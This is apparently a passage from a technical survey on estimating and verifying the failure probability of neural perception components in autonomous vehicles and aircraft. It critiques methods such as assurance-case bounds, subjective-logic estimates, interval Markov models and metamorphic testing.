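| Synthetic, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

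Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the robustness of the networks. But they also assume that the data follow the operational profile. If that assumption covers the test data, the test error rate already estimates the same probability, and a tenfold difference between the two estimates suggests that one is wrong.

The rule for empty cells is a likely cause of the difference. If a network that chooses between two classes is wrong on 90% of a cell, the vote assigns the wrong label and the method records a failure rate of 10% instead of 90%. This would also explain why the difference is largest for the sparse dataset, which leaves more cells empty. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote fails in regions where the network performs very badly, and suggest having people label such cells.

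The confidence limits are also too narrow. For the Siemens data, the 97.5% upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. One reason is that the calculation assumes independent errors, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The kernels in the density estimate have a bandwidth of 0.2, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells have similar errors in their probabilities. The published limit also matches their formula only if the numbers given as variances are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the limit should be about 0.9%.

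For images, the number of cells would be far too large. Dong and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They estimate the profile from 8 or 16 such numbers instead of thousands of pixels. They then test small disturbances around a random selection of *k* reconstructed images and average the failure rates, weighting each by the estimated density *w*ᵢ at that image:

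$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \hat\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

If the images already follow the operational profile, this formula counts common situations twice, because they supply more images and each of those images gets a larger weight. If the three weather conditions in the earlier example filled equal volumes of the compressed space, the formula would give a failure rate of 0.10% instead of 0.15%. The weights would be appropriate if the images were spread evenly over the compressed space.

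The local tests add information that a test set lacks. Dong and colleagues applied the method to sign detectors for a small ground robot. They had trained one detector on deliberately disturbed images to make it more robust, but its average precision on test data fell from 0.98 to 0.81. The assessment indicated that this training can make a detector less reliable overall if accuracy falls too far. In their underwater case study, however, the same kind of training reduced the estimated failure probability. They simplified the detector problem by removing images with more than one label, which would exclude most street scenes.

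### Kläs and colleagues: wrong labels and use outside the intended scope

Even a representative test leaves out some causes of failure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) adds terms for these causes to the test result. Its example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. A safety violation occurs if the component misses a sign and gives no warning that its output may be wrong. The probability of a violation must be at most 0.002, with 99.99% confidence.

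If nothing else could go wrong, the developers could test the component on 100,000 images of stop signs and accept it if it missed fewer than 149. The full argument uses

$$p_{\text{violation}} \le (p_{\text{test}} + p_{\text{label}})(1 - p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{warn}}) + p_{\text{out}}(1 - p_{\text{block}})$$

Its inputs are:

- *p*_test, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate from the test.
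- *p*_label, the probability that a test image has the wrong label. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a failure, because images that are hard to label are often hard for the network too.
- *p*_out, the probability of use outside the intended scope, for example across the French border or after a redesign of the signs. They assume that the component always fails there, because no test can represent everything outside the scope.
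- *p*_warn, a lower limit on the share of failures within the scope for which the component gives a warning.
- *p*_block, the share of out-of-scope use that the system detects, for example by checking its GPS position.

The output is an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the developers compare this limit with the target. They can also solve the inequality for *p*_test to find the test result needed to meet the target. The table adds one term at a time.

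| Term added | Assumed value | Highest *p*_test that meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | – | 0.0020 |
| Use outside the scope | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Warnings | 0.30 | 0.0021 |
| GPS check | 0.495 | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

The value for warnings comes from a sample of about 200 missed signs. The component gives a warning for 85 of them, or 42.5%, and the lower limit at 99.99% confidence is 30%.

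Combining two separate confidence limits wastes some of the evidence. Missing 200 signs in 100,000 images gives an upper limit of about 0.0026, just above the required 0.0025 even before any allowance for wrong labels. But a violation requires a missed sign without a warning, and the developers can count those directly. There are 115, which gives an upper limit of about 0.0016. Adding 0.00025 for undetected use outside the scope gives about 0.0019, which meets the requirement. Allowing for wrong labels would raise the total above 0.0025 again.

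The terms also limit which budgets an argument of this kind can support. The No Entry sign component has a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. If 0.05% of its use were outside the intended scope and went undetected, the worst-case assumption would exceed the budget before testing began. A labelling error rate of 0.1% would be five times the budget. For budgets this small, better labels and control over where the component operates can matter more than additional test images.

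Some terms in the equation are also hard to estimate. According to Kläs and colleagues, data alone are usually not enough to derive the probability of out-of-scope use, so experts must supply a suitably pessimistic value. They recommend monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs but question including them in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs for measuring how well the monitors work. A GPS check is easier to quantify. Kläs and colleagues also name biased data and correlated samples as threats to the test result, but the equation has no terms for them. The numbers in their example are illustrative, and they had not yet applied the argument to a real system.

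### CUBICS: a separate belief for each situation

Both methods produce a single figure for all conditions of use. The framework in *CUBICS* keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night, and updates it as field data arrive. Its inputs are a list of situations, beliefs about how often each occurs, and records of whether the component succeeded or failed.

It expresses the estimates in subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning that represents missing evidence explicitly. An opinion about a claim divides a total of 1 into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

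$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

The constant *W* is the weight of the prior, which the framework sets to 2. The expected probability of success is *b* + *au*, where the base rate *a* is the probability assumed before any evidence. With *a* = 0.5 and *W* = 2, this is the same calculation as the Bayesian update with a uniform prior. With no data, *u* = 1 and the expected probability of success is 0.5.

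The framework weights each situation's opinion by the belief that the situation occurs, then combines them into an overall opinion with its own uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the list of situations is complete and that the failure rate within each is constant.

The framework's developers first tested it on 5,000 simulated operations in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but stayed more uncertain for rare situations. This test mainly checks the arithmetic, because the simulated failures followed the framework's own assumptions.

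They then used a YOLOv12 object detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of annotated driving images. They sorted the 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day and counted how many of the annotated people the detector found. The table compares three situations with a single pooled rate.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
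| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled rate does not show the result in fog, but that result is based on 22 people, and the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 0.10 to 0.44. The fog result is a reason to collect more data in fog or to restrict use there until they are available. The rates do not measure safety, since a distant, half-hidden person counts as much as one directly in front of the car.

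When the framework combined all situations, the expected rate for people was again 0.653, but the variance was 21 times that of the pooled rate. The standard deviation rose from about 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. For cars, trucks and bicycles, the variance was 15 to 25 times as high.

The developers conclude that the pooled rate may be overconfident, but this does not follow for the average over these particular images. The expected values agree because the weights came from the same images, and a pooled count of independent trials is a valid estimate of the average when the mix of situations matches use. It becomes misleading when the mix changes, which the trial did not test. However, the pooled interval is probably too narrow because the count treats every person as an independent trial, even though many appear in the same image.

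### Priors and misjudged conditions

To test the influence of the prior, the developers changed the base rate *a* from 0.1 to 0.9. The expected detection rate in clear daytime conditions stayed at 0.650, but in fog at dawn or dusk it rose from 0.217 to 0.283. This increase is small because a prior with *W* = 2 counts for only two observations. If an expert's opinion counted for 20 observations, the same change in the base rate would raise the estimate for fog from 0.17 to 0.55.

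Misjudged conditions are a bigger problem. In another test, the developers reassigned up to half of the results from clear daytime scenes to other conditions to simulate mistakes by a weather classifier. The estimate for snow at night rose moderately, while the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk rose noticeably even when little data was misplaced. The developers report that uncertainty also increased and conclude that such mistakes do not make the results overconfident.

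Moving 1% of the clear daytime results to fog adds about 42 people to the fog results. Under the framework's formulas, the expected detection rate in fog then rises from 0.25 to 0.51, and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. A small error in classifying the weather therefore makes the detector look both better and more thoroughly tested in fog, where there is the least evidence.

When the weather is uncertain, the framework divides each result between the possible situations. If there is an 80% chance that the weather was clear and a 20% chance of fog, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in clear weather and 0.2 to those in fog. This ignores the evidence that a failure provides about the weather. If the failure rate is 0.001 in clear weather and 0.1 in fog, Bayes' theorem gives a 96% probability that the failure happened in fog, so the rule would make fog look safer than it is. Neither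 trial tested this rule, because the simulation and the image labels both specified the situation exactly.

Defining situations in more detail would make the assumption of a constant failure rate more plausible but leave less data for each situation. Ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 situations. The developers also note that the framework never reduces the weight of old evidence, so its estimates can become outdated if performance drifts.

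### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a component processes live sensor data in a real vehicle but its output does not affect the vehicle's behaviour, so developers can observe failures without putting anyone at risk. *CUBICS* presents shadow mode as a source of field data for its estimates, although the trial used labelled validation images instead.

Shadow mode provides inputs in the proportions that fleet encounters them, including combinations of conditions that nobody thought to put in a test set. Measuring these frequencies from the recordings does not require labels for the objects in the images. The recordings represent later use only if the later vehicles drive in similar places and conditions. As with the traffic data in the motorway model, the frequencies may also change once the component is in control.

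Counting failures is harder in operation than in testing because live images come without correct answers. Developers could compare the pedestrian detector's output with the driver's braking, but this would reveal only the missed pedestrians for whom the driver had to brake. They could also compare it with a second sensor's output, but fog may impair both sensors. Reviewers can label the recordings afterwards, but the cost grows with the number of scenes.

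Reviewers need to label only some of the recordings. Suppose a fleet records a million pedestrian encounters with the weather shares and failure rates of the first example. About 1,000 of them take place in fog. If reviewers label all of these and random samples of 5,000 encounters in rain and 50,000 in clear weather, they can estimate the overall failure rate with a relative standard error of about 10%. This requires labeling less than 6% of the recordings.

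Small failure budgets are still impractical to verify for rare conditions. By the failure-free rule, supporting a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for fog would take about 15,000 independent encounters in fog without a failure. If fog accounts for 0.1% of encounters, the fleet would have to record about 15 million encounters in total.

After an update to the network, the old failure counts no longer apply, but developers can run the new version on the stored recordings. The recordings remain valid test data only if the developers did not use them to train or tune the new version.

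## Verifying the whole control loop

How often a car crashes depends not only on its detector's error rate but also on when the errors occur, how the controller reacts to them and how quickly the car can stop. Engineers can combine these factors in one model and calculate the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state. The method works for networks of any size, because the model represents the network only by how often it gives each output in each situation. Its main weakness is that these frequencies usually leave out a detector's tendency to miss the same obstacle repeatedly.

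### The same detector in different systems

Suppose a car has three chances to detect an obstacle as it approaches. The detector misses the obstacle with probability 0.5 at long distance, 0.2 at medium distance and 0.05 at short distance, and a single detection is enough for the car to stop in time. If the misses are independent, the car collides with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005.

This detector's average miss rate is 0.25. A detector that misses 25% of obstacles at every distance has the same average, but its collision probability would be 0.25³, or about 0.016, three times as high. On a wet road, the vehicle may not be able to stop in time if it detects the obstacle only on the third chance. The first detector's collision probability would then be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, twenty times the original figure, although its error rates are the same.

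A network's errors also affect its later inputs. If a network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway makes a mistake, the aircraft drifts off the centreline and the camera takes the next images from an unusual angle, where the network may be less accurate. A test on a fixed set of images does not include this feedback.

### From labelled outputs to a collision probability

The calculation has four steps:

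1. **Record outputs together with the true state.** Engineers run the component in known states, such as measured distances from an obstacle, and record what it reports in each.
2. **Build a perception abstraction.** They divide the states into bins and count how often the component gives each output in each bin. The result is a small probabilistic model that stands in for both the sensor and the network.
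3. **Add the controller and the dynamics.** The controller's rules determine the action for each output, and the equations of motion determine the next state.
4. **Run a model checker.** A program such as PRISM or Storm calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, combine the parts with a formula of this form:

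$$P(s, s') = \sum_{y} \alpha(y \mid s)\,[\,f(s, g(y)) = s'\,]$$

Here α(*y* | *s*) is the probability that the component outputs *y* in state *s*, *g* is the controller and *f* is the dynamics. The square bracket equals 1 if the output *y* leads to the next state *s*′, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the probabilities of all outputs that take the system from *s* to *s*′.

In the three-chance example, the states are "far", "middle", "near", "stopped" and "collision". The model checker can work backwards. From "near", the collision probability is 0.05. From "middle" it is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and from "far" it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The same principle applies to realistic models, which have thousands of transitions.

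If the developers change the braking rule, they only have to repeat the last two steps. They can keep the perception data as long as the new rule keeps the car in states that the data cover.

### Intervals and open choices

The miss rates come from a finite sample, so engineers know them only approximately. They can replace each probability with a confidence interval, which turns the model into an interval Markov decision process. This model leaves some choices open and allows each transition probability to take any value within its interval. The model checker calculates the worst result that the intervals and choices allow.

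Suppose the three miss rates lie between 0.45 and 0.55, between 0.15 and 0.25, and between 0.03 and 0.08. The collision probability is at most 0.55 × 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.011, and at least 0.002.

Open choices represent things the engineers cannot assign a probability to. For example, they may know the car's speed only to within a range, and at the top of that range the car may pass through the middle distance before the camera takes a picture. The upper bound must then cover the case in which the car loses its second chance, so it rises to 0.55 × 0.08 = 0.044. Similar choices arise whenever a bin contains states that lead to different next bins.

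The engineers have to divide the permitted error probability among the intervals, as testers do when they make several claims from one set of results. For 95% confidence in the result, each of the three intervals needs a confidence level of about 98.3%. Around 600 independent tests at each distance would produce intervals roughly as narrow as those in the example.

### Obstacles that the detector never sees

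The bound of 0.011 assumes that misses are independent once the distance is known. Suppose instead that the detector never sees 1% of obstacles, perhaps because they have an unusual shape, and that the overall miss rates are still 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. For the other 99%, the miss rates must then be slightly lower, at about 0.495, 0.192 and 0.040. The collision probability is

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.495 \times 0.192 \times 0.040 \approx 0.0138$$

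This is above the upper bound, even though all three true miss rates lie inside their intervals. The intervals account for sampling error but not for persistent failure. More data would narrow them and move the upper bound down towards 0.005, further from the true value.

The bound fails because of the third chance to detect the obstacle. On approaches where the detector has already missed twice, its miss rate at short distance is about 0.13 instead of 0.05, because obstacles that it never detects make up a large share of these approaches. The same kind of dependence between images undermined the binomial formula for the No Entry sign.

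Engineers can correct the model by adding the number of previous misses to the state, but this leaves much less data for the states that matter most. Only about 62 of 600 approaches would have two misses, and the interval for the rate of a third miss would run from roughly 5% to 26%.

They could also count the approaches on which the detector misses the obstacle all three times. If failures persist, they would expect about eight such approaches in 600, compared with three if misses were independent. As with the No Entry sign, this requires recordings of whole approaches rather than separate images.

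### Emergency braking in a driving simulator

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the interval method to a car approaching a stationary obstacle. It divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculates a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. It also splits the permitted error probability across the bins, so that the confidence applies to the whole model.

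Detection probability can also vary within a bin. The confidence interval covers the average detection probability in the bin, but the car is at a single distance, where the probability may be higher or lower. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a smooth curve that relates detection probability to distance, and measure how much the curve changes across the bin. They extend the interval by that amount in both directions.

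The first experiment used a simulated detector whose detection probability falls smoothly with distance. The probability is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.50 at 35 metres, so a bin from 30 to 35 metres would need an extension of about 0.12 on each side. A bin from 30 to 40 metres would need about 0.24. Wider bins contain more data, so they have narrower confidence intervals, but they need larger extensions.

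The bounds contained the observed safety probability for every bin width tested. Without the extension, they contained it only for very narrow bins.

The second experiment used the object detector YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the perception abstraction, the team drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s and collected 181,000 detection results. They then tested the braking system in 500 runs, starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the crash probability is 0.62 to 0.70.

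The car in this scenario has little time to brake. To stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle, it has to slow down at about 4.4 m/s² if it brakes immediately and 8 m/s² if it brakes a second later. The controller also has no memory, so the car stops braking whenever the detector misses the obstacle in an image. A single detection is therefore not enough to prevent a crash.

For every bin width, the calculated range contained the whole confidence interval for the observed result. The ranges from an earlier method, which used the measured detection rates without intervals, never contained the true probability. These results are good evidence that treating measured rates as exact is unsafe, but weaker evidence that the new method is precise, because a wide range is more likely to contain the right answer. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their bounds in the first experiment as quite conservative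 for wide bins and leave tighter ones to future work.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Variation within a bin.** The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much as the real detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this was largely true in their experiments but have not established when it holds. A detector that fails only between 31 and 32 metres could violate the assumption, because a smooth curve would hardly register the gap.
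- **Independent data.** The 181,000 results come from 500 runs. A five-metre bin contains about 4,300 results, or roughly nine from each run. If the nine results from a run always agreed, the bin would contain only 500 independent observations, and its confidence interval should be about three times as wide.
- **No memory in the errors.** The detection probability depends only on the current state. In CARLA, every run used the same obstacle, so the experiment could not include obstacles that the detector never sees.

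### A proved bound and a check in new environments

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a step for systems that move to a new environment. They build an interval Markov decision process from data in the original environment and use a model checker to find a lower bound on the probability of success. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate a degree of belief that the original intervals still apply there.

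In their main example, which does not use a camera, an agent moves across a square of 12 by 12 units towards a target at (10, 10), and random Gaussian noise disturbs its estimates of the target's position. The agent succeeds if it comes within 2 units of the target in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The team divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 position estimates in each.

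From the start position at (0, 0), the proved probability of success was at least 0.69. The agent succeeded in all 4,000 runs in the original environment (four sets of 1,000). By the failure-free rule, this puts the failure probability below 0.00075 with 95% confidence. The proved upper limit on the failure probability, 0.31, is about 400 times that figure.

Much of this gap seems to come from tile size. In a separate comparison, the proved probability of success rose from 0.036 with tiles one unit wide to 0.695 with 0.75-unit tiles and 0.9998 with 0.5-unit tiles. But the bound of 0.69 also comes from 0.5-unit tiles, and a third passage gives 0.5837 for what appears to be the same set-up. Peper and colleagues do not explain these differences, so 0.9998, 0.69 and 0.5837 are all weak evidence.

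The second example does use images. A car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy images. The proved probability of success was 0.9991 from two starting states. In both, the car is close to the goal and at or near its top speed. From one of them, it would reach the goal in about four time steps if it kept that speed. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly, especially for systems with non-linear dynamics like this one.

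The algorithm corrects the intervals for the number of different estimates the network can give in each state, but not for the number of states. It divides the permitted error probability α only by the number of possible estimates. With α = 0.05, an average of up to 5% of the states, or about 29 of the 576 tiles, may therefore contain at least one wrong interval. The theorem that gives the overall guarantee assumes that the whole model is correct with confidence 1 − α, but the algorithm does not ensure this.

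Dividing by the number of states as well would fix the problem but moderately widen the intervals. In the second example, which has 1,008 tiles and 11 possible estimates, the intervals would be about 60% wider by the normal approximation, which would lower the proved probabilities of success.

The algorithm has two smaller gaps. It calculates intervals only for estimates that occurred in the data, although an estimate that never occurred in 200 samples could still have a probability of up to 1.5%. It also has no equivalent of Cleaveland and colleagues' extension for variation within a bin.

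### How much confidence transfers to a new environment

To check a new environment, Peper and colleagues start from a uniform prior over the probabilities of the different estimates in each tile and update it with the new data. They then sample from the posterior. The share of samples that fall inside the old intervals is the confidence that the model is valid for that tile.

On new data from the original environment, the median confidence across the tiles was between 0.65 and 0.78. It was zero in ten environments where the position estimates were deliberately shifted by at least 2.45 units, so the check separated the two groups perfectly.

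The shifted environments were easy to recognise, however, because the agent's success rate had already fallen to 51% in the mildest of them and to 2.5% in the most severe. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the model. Such a check would be most useful for these smaller shifts, since a failure rate of about half is obvious without a statistical model.

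The median is also too weak to support the guarantee. The proof requires the intervals to hold in every tile, but a median of 0.78 means that half the tiles have a confidence of 0.78 or less. Peper and colleagues describe the minimum as the conservative measure but prefer the median because tiles with little data have very low confidence. The median is reasonable for detecting a change of environment, but it does not justify applying the proved success probability to the new environment.

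Even the minimum tile confidence would be too optimistic for the whole model. The method updates the belief for each tile separately, so the probability that all the intervals hold is the product of the individual confidences. If each of the 576 tiles had a confidence of 0.999, the confidence in the whole model would be only 0.56.

### Separate models for light and dark

When a persistent condition such as poor lighting causes the errors, engineers can build a separate perception abstraction for each condition. Watson and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, a network Boeing developed to estimate an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline of a taxiway. They sorted an existing dataset into bright and dark images. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

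The errors were also skewed to one side. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network reported its position and heading correctly for 499 dark images. For 621 others, it reported the right position but a heading more than 11 degrees off to that side. Such errors are more dangerous than ones that cancel out, because a controller acting on them will keep steering the aircraft the same way.

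Watson and colleagues call a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps a scenario. The model checker summarises each scenario with a matrix *A*, which gives the probabilities of moving between the safe states, and a vector *b*, which gives the probability of failure from each starting state. For one scenario followed by another, the failure probabilities are

$$b_1 + A_1 b_2$$

The first term covers failures during the first scenario, and the second term covers aircraft that survive the first scenario but fail during the second. Engineers can therefore analyse a long taxi route without modelling the whole route at once.

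The table shows the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline or from the correct heading during two 20-step scenarios. In every column, the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting as described.

| Lighting | Centred and straight | Close to the centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
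| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

For the first starting condition, the failure probability is 18 times as high in the dark as in bright light, although the heading error rate is only about five times as high. This is another sign that component error rates are a poor guide to system behaviour.

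The pooled model treats the lighting as if it were chosen at random at every step. Its result is ten times the correct value for a bright taxiway and a little over half the correct value for a dark one. When the lighting stays constant within each run, the pooled result is close to the average over all runs only if about half the runs are in the dark.

The separate models account for persistent failure only under conditions that somebody has identified. Within the "dark" scenario, the model still treats errors as independent from step to step. If the network fails on wet taxiways at night but works on dry ones, the model for darkness misses the persistent failure on wet taxiways, just as the pooled model would.

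Engineers may not know in what order the conditions will occur. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting distributions with two properties. From any distribution in the set, every scenario has a failure probability of at most ε, and the aircraft's distribution after surviving it is still in the set. The failure probability over *k* scenarios in any order is then at most

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$$

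For bright and dark scenarios in any order, they found such a set with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.84 after five scenarios. The rule is more useful when ε is very small, and if ε is zero, the bound stays at zero however long the journey is.

The analysis can also guide decisions about where to use a system. In a second study, a simulated model racing car used a laser scanner to navigate a track. Its worst-case failure probability over four track segments was 0.338 for left turns, 0.069 for right turns and zero for straight sections. A designer could allow the car on clockwise circuits while improving its left turns.

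Watson and colleagues use measured error frequencies without confidence intervals, so their results don't account for sampling error. They also advise treating the calculated probabilities with caution because the models are highly simplified. For TaxiNet, the model represents the whole state of the aircraft with five classes of position and three of heading. The comparison between bright and dark is more reliable than any single number in the table.

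### Choosing a controller from the perception model

Engineers can use a perception abstraction to design the controller as well as check it. Suppose the detector in the three-chance example also reports a non-existent obstacle in 2% of images, independently from one image to the next. The table compares three braking rules.

| Rule | Collision probability | Collision probability if 1% of obstacles are never seen | Probability of braking for no reason |
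|---|---|---|---|
| Brake after any detection | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.059 |
| Ignore detections at long distance | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| Brake only after two detections | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.001 |

The best rule depends on the failure budgets for collisions and unnecessary braking. A controller with a few more outputs and states can have millions of possible rules, so engineers need a program to search them.

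Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) automate this kind of search in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*. They describe the network by how often it confuses each class with the others and generate controllers that, in the resulting model, satisfy the stated requirements. When objectives conflict, they look for the best compromises.

A synthesised controller is optimal only for the model, and mistakes in the perception abstraction can change which controller is chosen. If misses are independent, ignoring long-distance detections doubles the collision probability. If failures persist, it raises the probability by less than a third, which a designer might accept to avoid unnecessary braking. It is therefore important to test the chosen controller on whole approaches, even though the search has already "verified" it.

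### Collision avoidance with a small network

If a network's inputs are a few physical quantities, engineers can analyse the network directly, without a perception abstraction. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) combines this analysis with model checking for networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. The networks are loosely based on the same family of aircraft systems as ACAS Xu, and each has four inputs and five layers of 25 neurons.

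The method proceeds as follows:

1. **Divide the inputs into cells.** Each cell covers a range of altitudes, vertical speeds and times until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
2. **List the possible advisories.** A verification tool determines every advisory that the network could give somewhere in the cell. If there are several, the method splits the cell until only one remains or the cell reaches a minimum size.
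3. **Calculate the probability of a near collision.** The method assumes the worst possible advisory in each cell and the worst cell that the aircraft could reach next.

In symbols, the probability for a cell *c* is

$$\Pr(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_{i} p_i \max_{c' \in C'_i} \Pr(c')$$

Here *A*_c contains the possible advisories, *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th movement of the aircraft, and *C*′ᵢ contains the cells that this movement could reach. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

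Splitting cells only where necessary cut the time for the second step on the full problem to about 11 minutes, from an estimated four and a half hours with a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

The result is closer to the kind of figure used in a failure budget than the ACAS Xu violation rates are, because it gives the probability that an encounter ends in a near collision.

The bounds are sound for the assumed aircraft movements and have no confidence level attached. They do not cover input errors, because the network in the model always receives the true state.

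The assumed movements have the same weakness as the perception abstractions. In the model, a pilot told to climb or descend has a 20% chance in each second of accelerating in the wrong direction, but the chance of doing so for five seconds in a row is only 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If 1% of pilots misunderstood an advisory and flew the wrong way for five seconds, such errors would be about 30 times as common as in the model.

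Katz and colleagues state that their method will not scale to images, for the same reason as box splitting.

### A generative model in place of the camera

A generative model can reduce the number of inputs. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) train a generator network to produce a plausible camera image from an aircraft's position and heading and a few numbers that control the image's other features. They then connect the generator's output to the controller's input and analyse the two networks as one. The combined network has only a few inputs, so existing tools can verify it.

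The approach has an advantage over a perception abstraction. A proof that allows the additional numbers to take any value in their range at every step covers every possible pattern of errors, including errors that persist for a whole run, because it does not multiply probabilities. Assigning probabilities to these numbers and drawing new values at each step would bring back the assumption of independence.

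The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a wet taxiway with reflected lights, the proof does not cover that scene, even if the aircraft's position and heading are within the verified range. The proof also does not establish that the generated images resemble real ones closely enough for the network to react in the same way.

Newer techniques, such as neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting, reconstruct photorealistic scenes from photographs. Peper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such a model can be a sound substitute for the real camera. A more realistic generator would also be a larger network, which is harder to verify.

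## Generating test data

A generator that turns an aircraft's position into a camera image can also produce test data. Engineers need such data because recordings contain few situations in which a failure would be dangerous. Near misses are rare, staging them is expensive, and nobody can ethically send a child into the path of a moving car to test the car's detector. *V&V of machine learning-based systems using simulators*, a method description from the VALU3S research project, rates road testing as expensive, dangerous and ineffective.

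A recording also cannot respond to the software under test. If the software brakes earlier than the human driver did, the rest of the recording no longer matches the vehicle's situation. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) contrasts such open-loop tests with closed-loop tests, in which the surroundings respond to what the vehicle does.

Runway detection for automatic landing is an example of the shortage. A camera in the aircraft's nose films the approach, a network marks the runway, and later processing works out the aircraft's position. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, found no public dataset of such images. They hand-labelled 103 images from videos of real landings and generated more than 16,000 others with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. By the failure-free rule, finding the runway in all 103 real images would show with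 95% confidence only that the miss rate is at most 2.9%, or about 7.6% if testers count each of the 38 runways as one sample.

### Finding failures, covering conditions and estimating a rate

Testers generate data to find failures, to cover the operational design domain, or to estimate a failure rate. A test set that suits one of these purposes is usually wrong for the others.

To find failures, testers want images that the detector is likely to get wrong, however rare, such as worn runway markings in low sun. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) define a good test dataset as one that uncovers defects, and expect measured performance to fall as testers add to it. To cover the operational design domain, testers need images of every relevant situation, including easy ones. To estimate a failure rate, they need situations in the same proportions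 as in the operational profile, or a known correction for the difference, such as the weights in importance sampling.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the second version of the runway dataset, is designed for coverage. It defines the permitted positions and attitudes of an aircraft between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway, and draws each value uniformly from its range. At the far end, the range includes bank angles of up to 30 degrees. Aircraft rarely bank that steeply on a normal approach, so a detector's miss rate on this dataset is not its miss rate in service. The generator also accepts recorded flight paths, which would give realistic positions, but testers would still need a mix of airports and weather that matches service.

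The same caution applies to simulated driving. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports collisions in 127 of 1,024 scenarios, or 12.4%. Half the scenarios involved vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, and 17.4% of these ended in a collision, compared with 7.4% of those involving other vehicles. The overall rate reflects this equal mix of scenarios.

### Transformed images and the test oracle problem

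Every test needs a test oracle to decide whether the output is correct. A person can mark the runway in a recorded image, but this is slow, so generating a million images is of little use if people have to label them all. The difficulty of obtaining correct answers for new inputs is called the test oracle problem.

One solution is to change an existing image in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output. If *T* is the change to the image and *S* is the corresponding change to the output, a correct detector *f* should satisfy

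$$f(T(x)) = S(f(x))$$

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a model's output should change when its input changes in a known way. If testers make an image slightly darker, a runway detector should find the runway in the same place. If they mirror a 1,024-pixel-wide image left to right, a runway centred 400 pixels from the left edge should move to 624 pixels. Testers allow a small tolerance because the detector's boxes will shift by a few pixels anyway.

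The method turns recorded images into pairs of images, and testers can automatically compare the detector's outputs for each pair without knowing where the runway is. However, a detector that misses the runway in both images passes the comparison. The number of failed comparisons therefore measures inconsistency and can be much lower than the number of errors.

A transformation can also change the correct answer by accident. Darkening an image can make the runway impossible for anyone to see, and mirroring it reverses the runway's painted number, producing an image no real camera would record.

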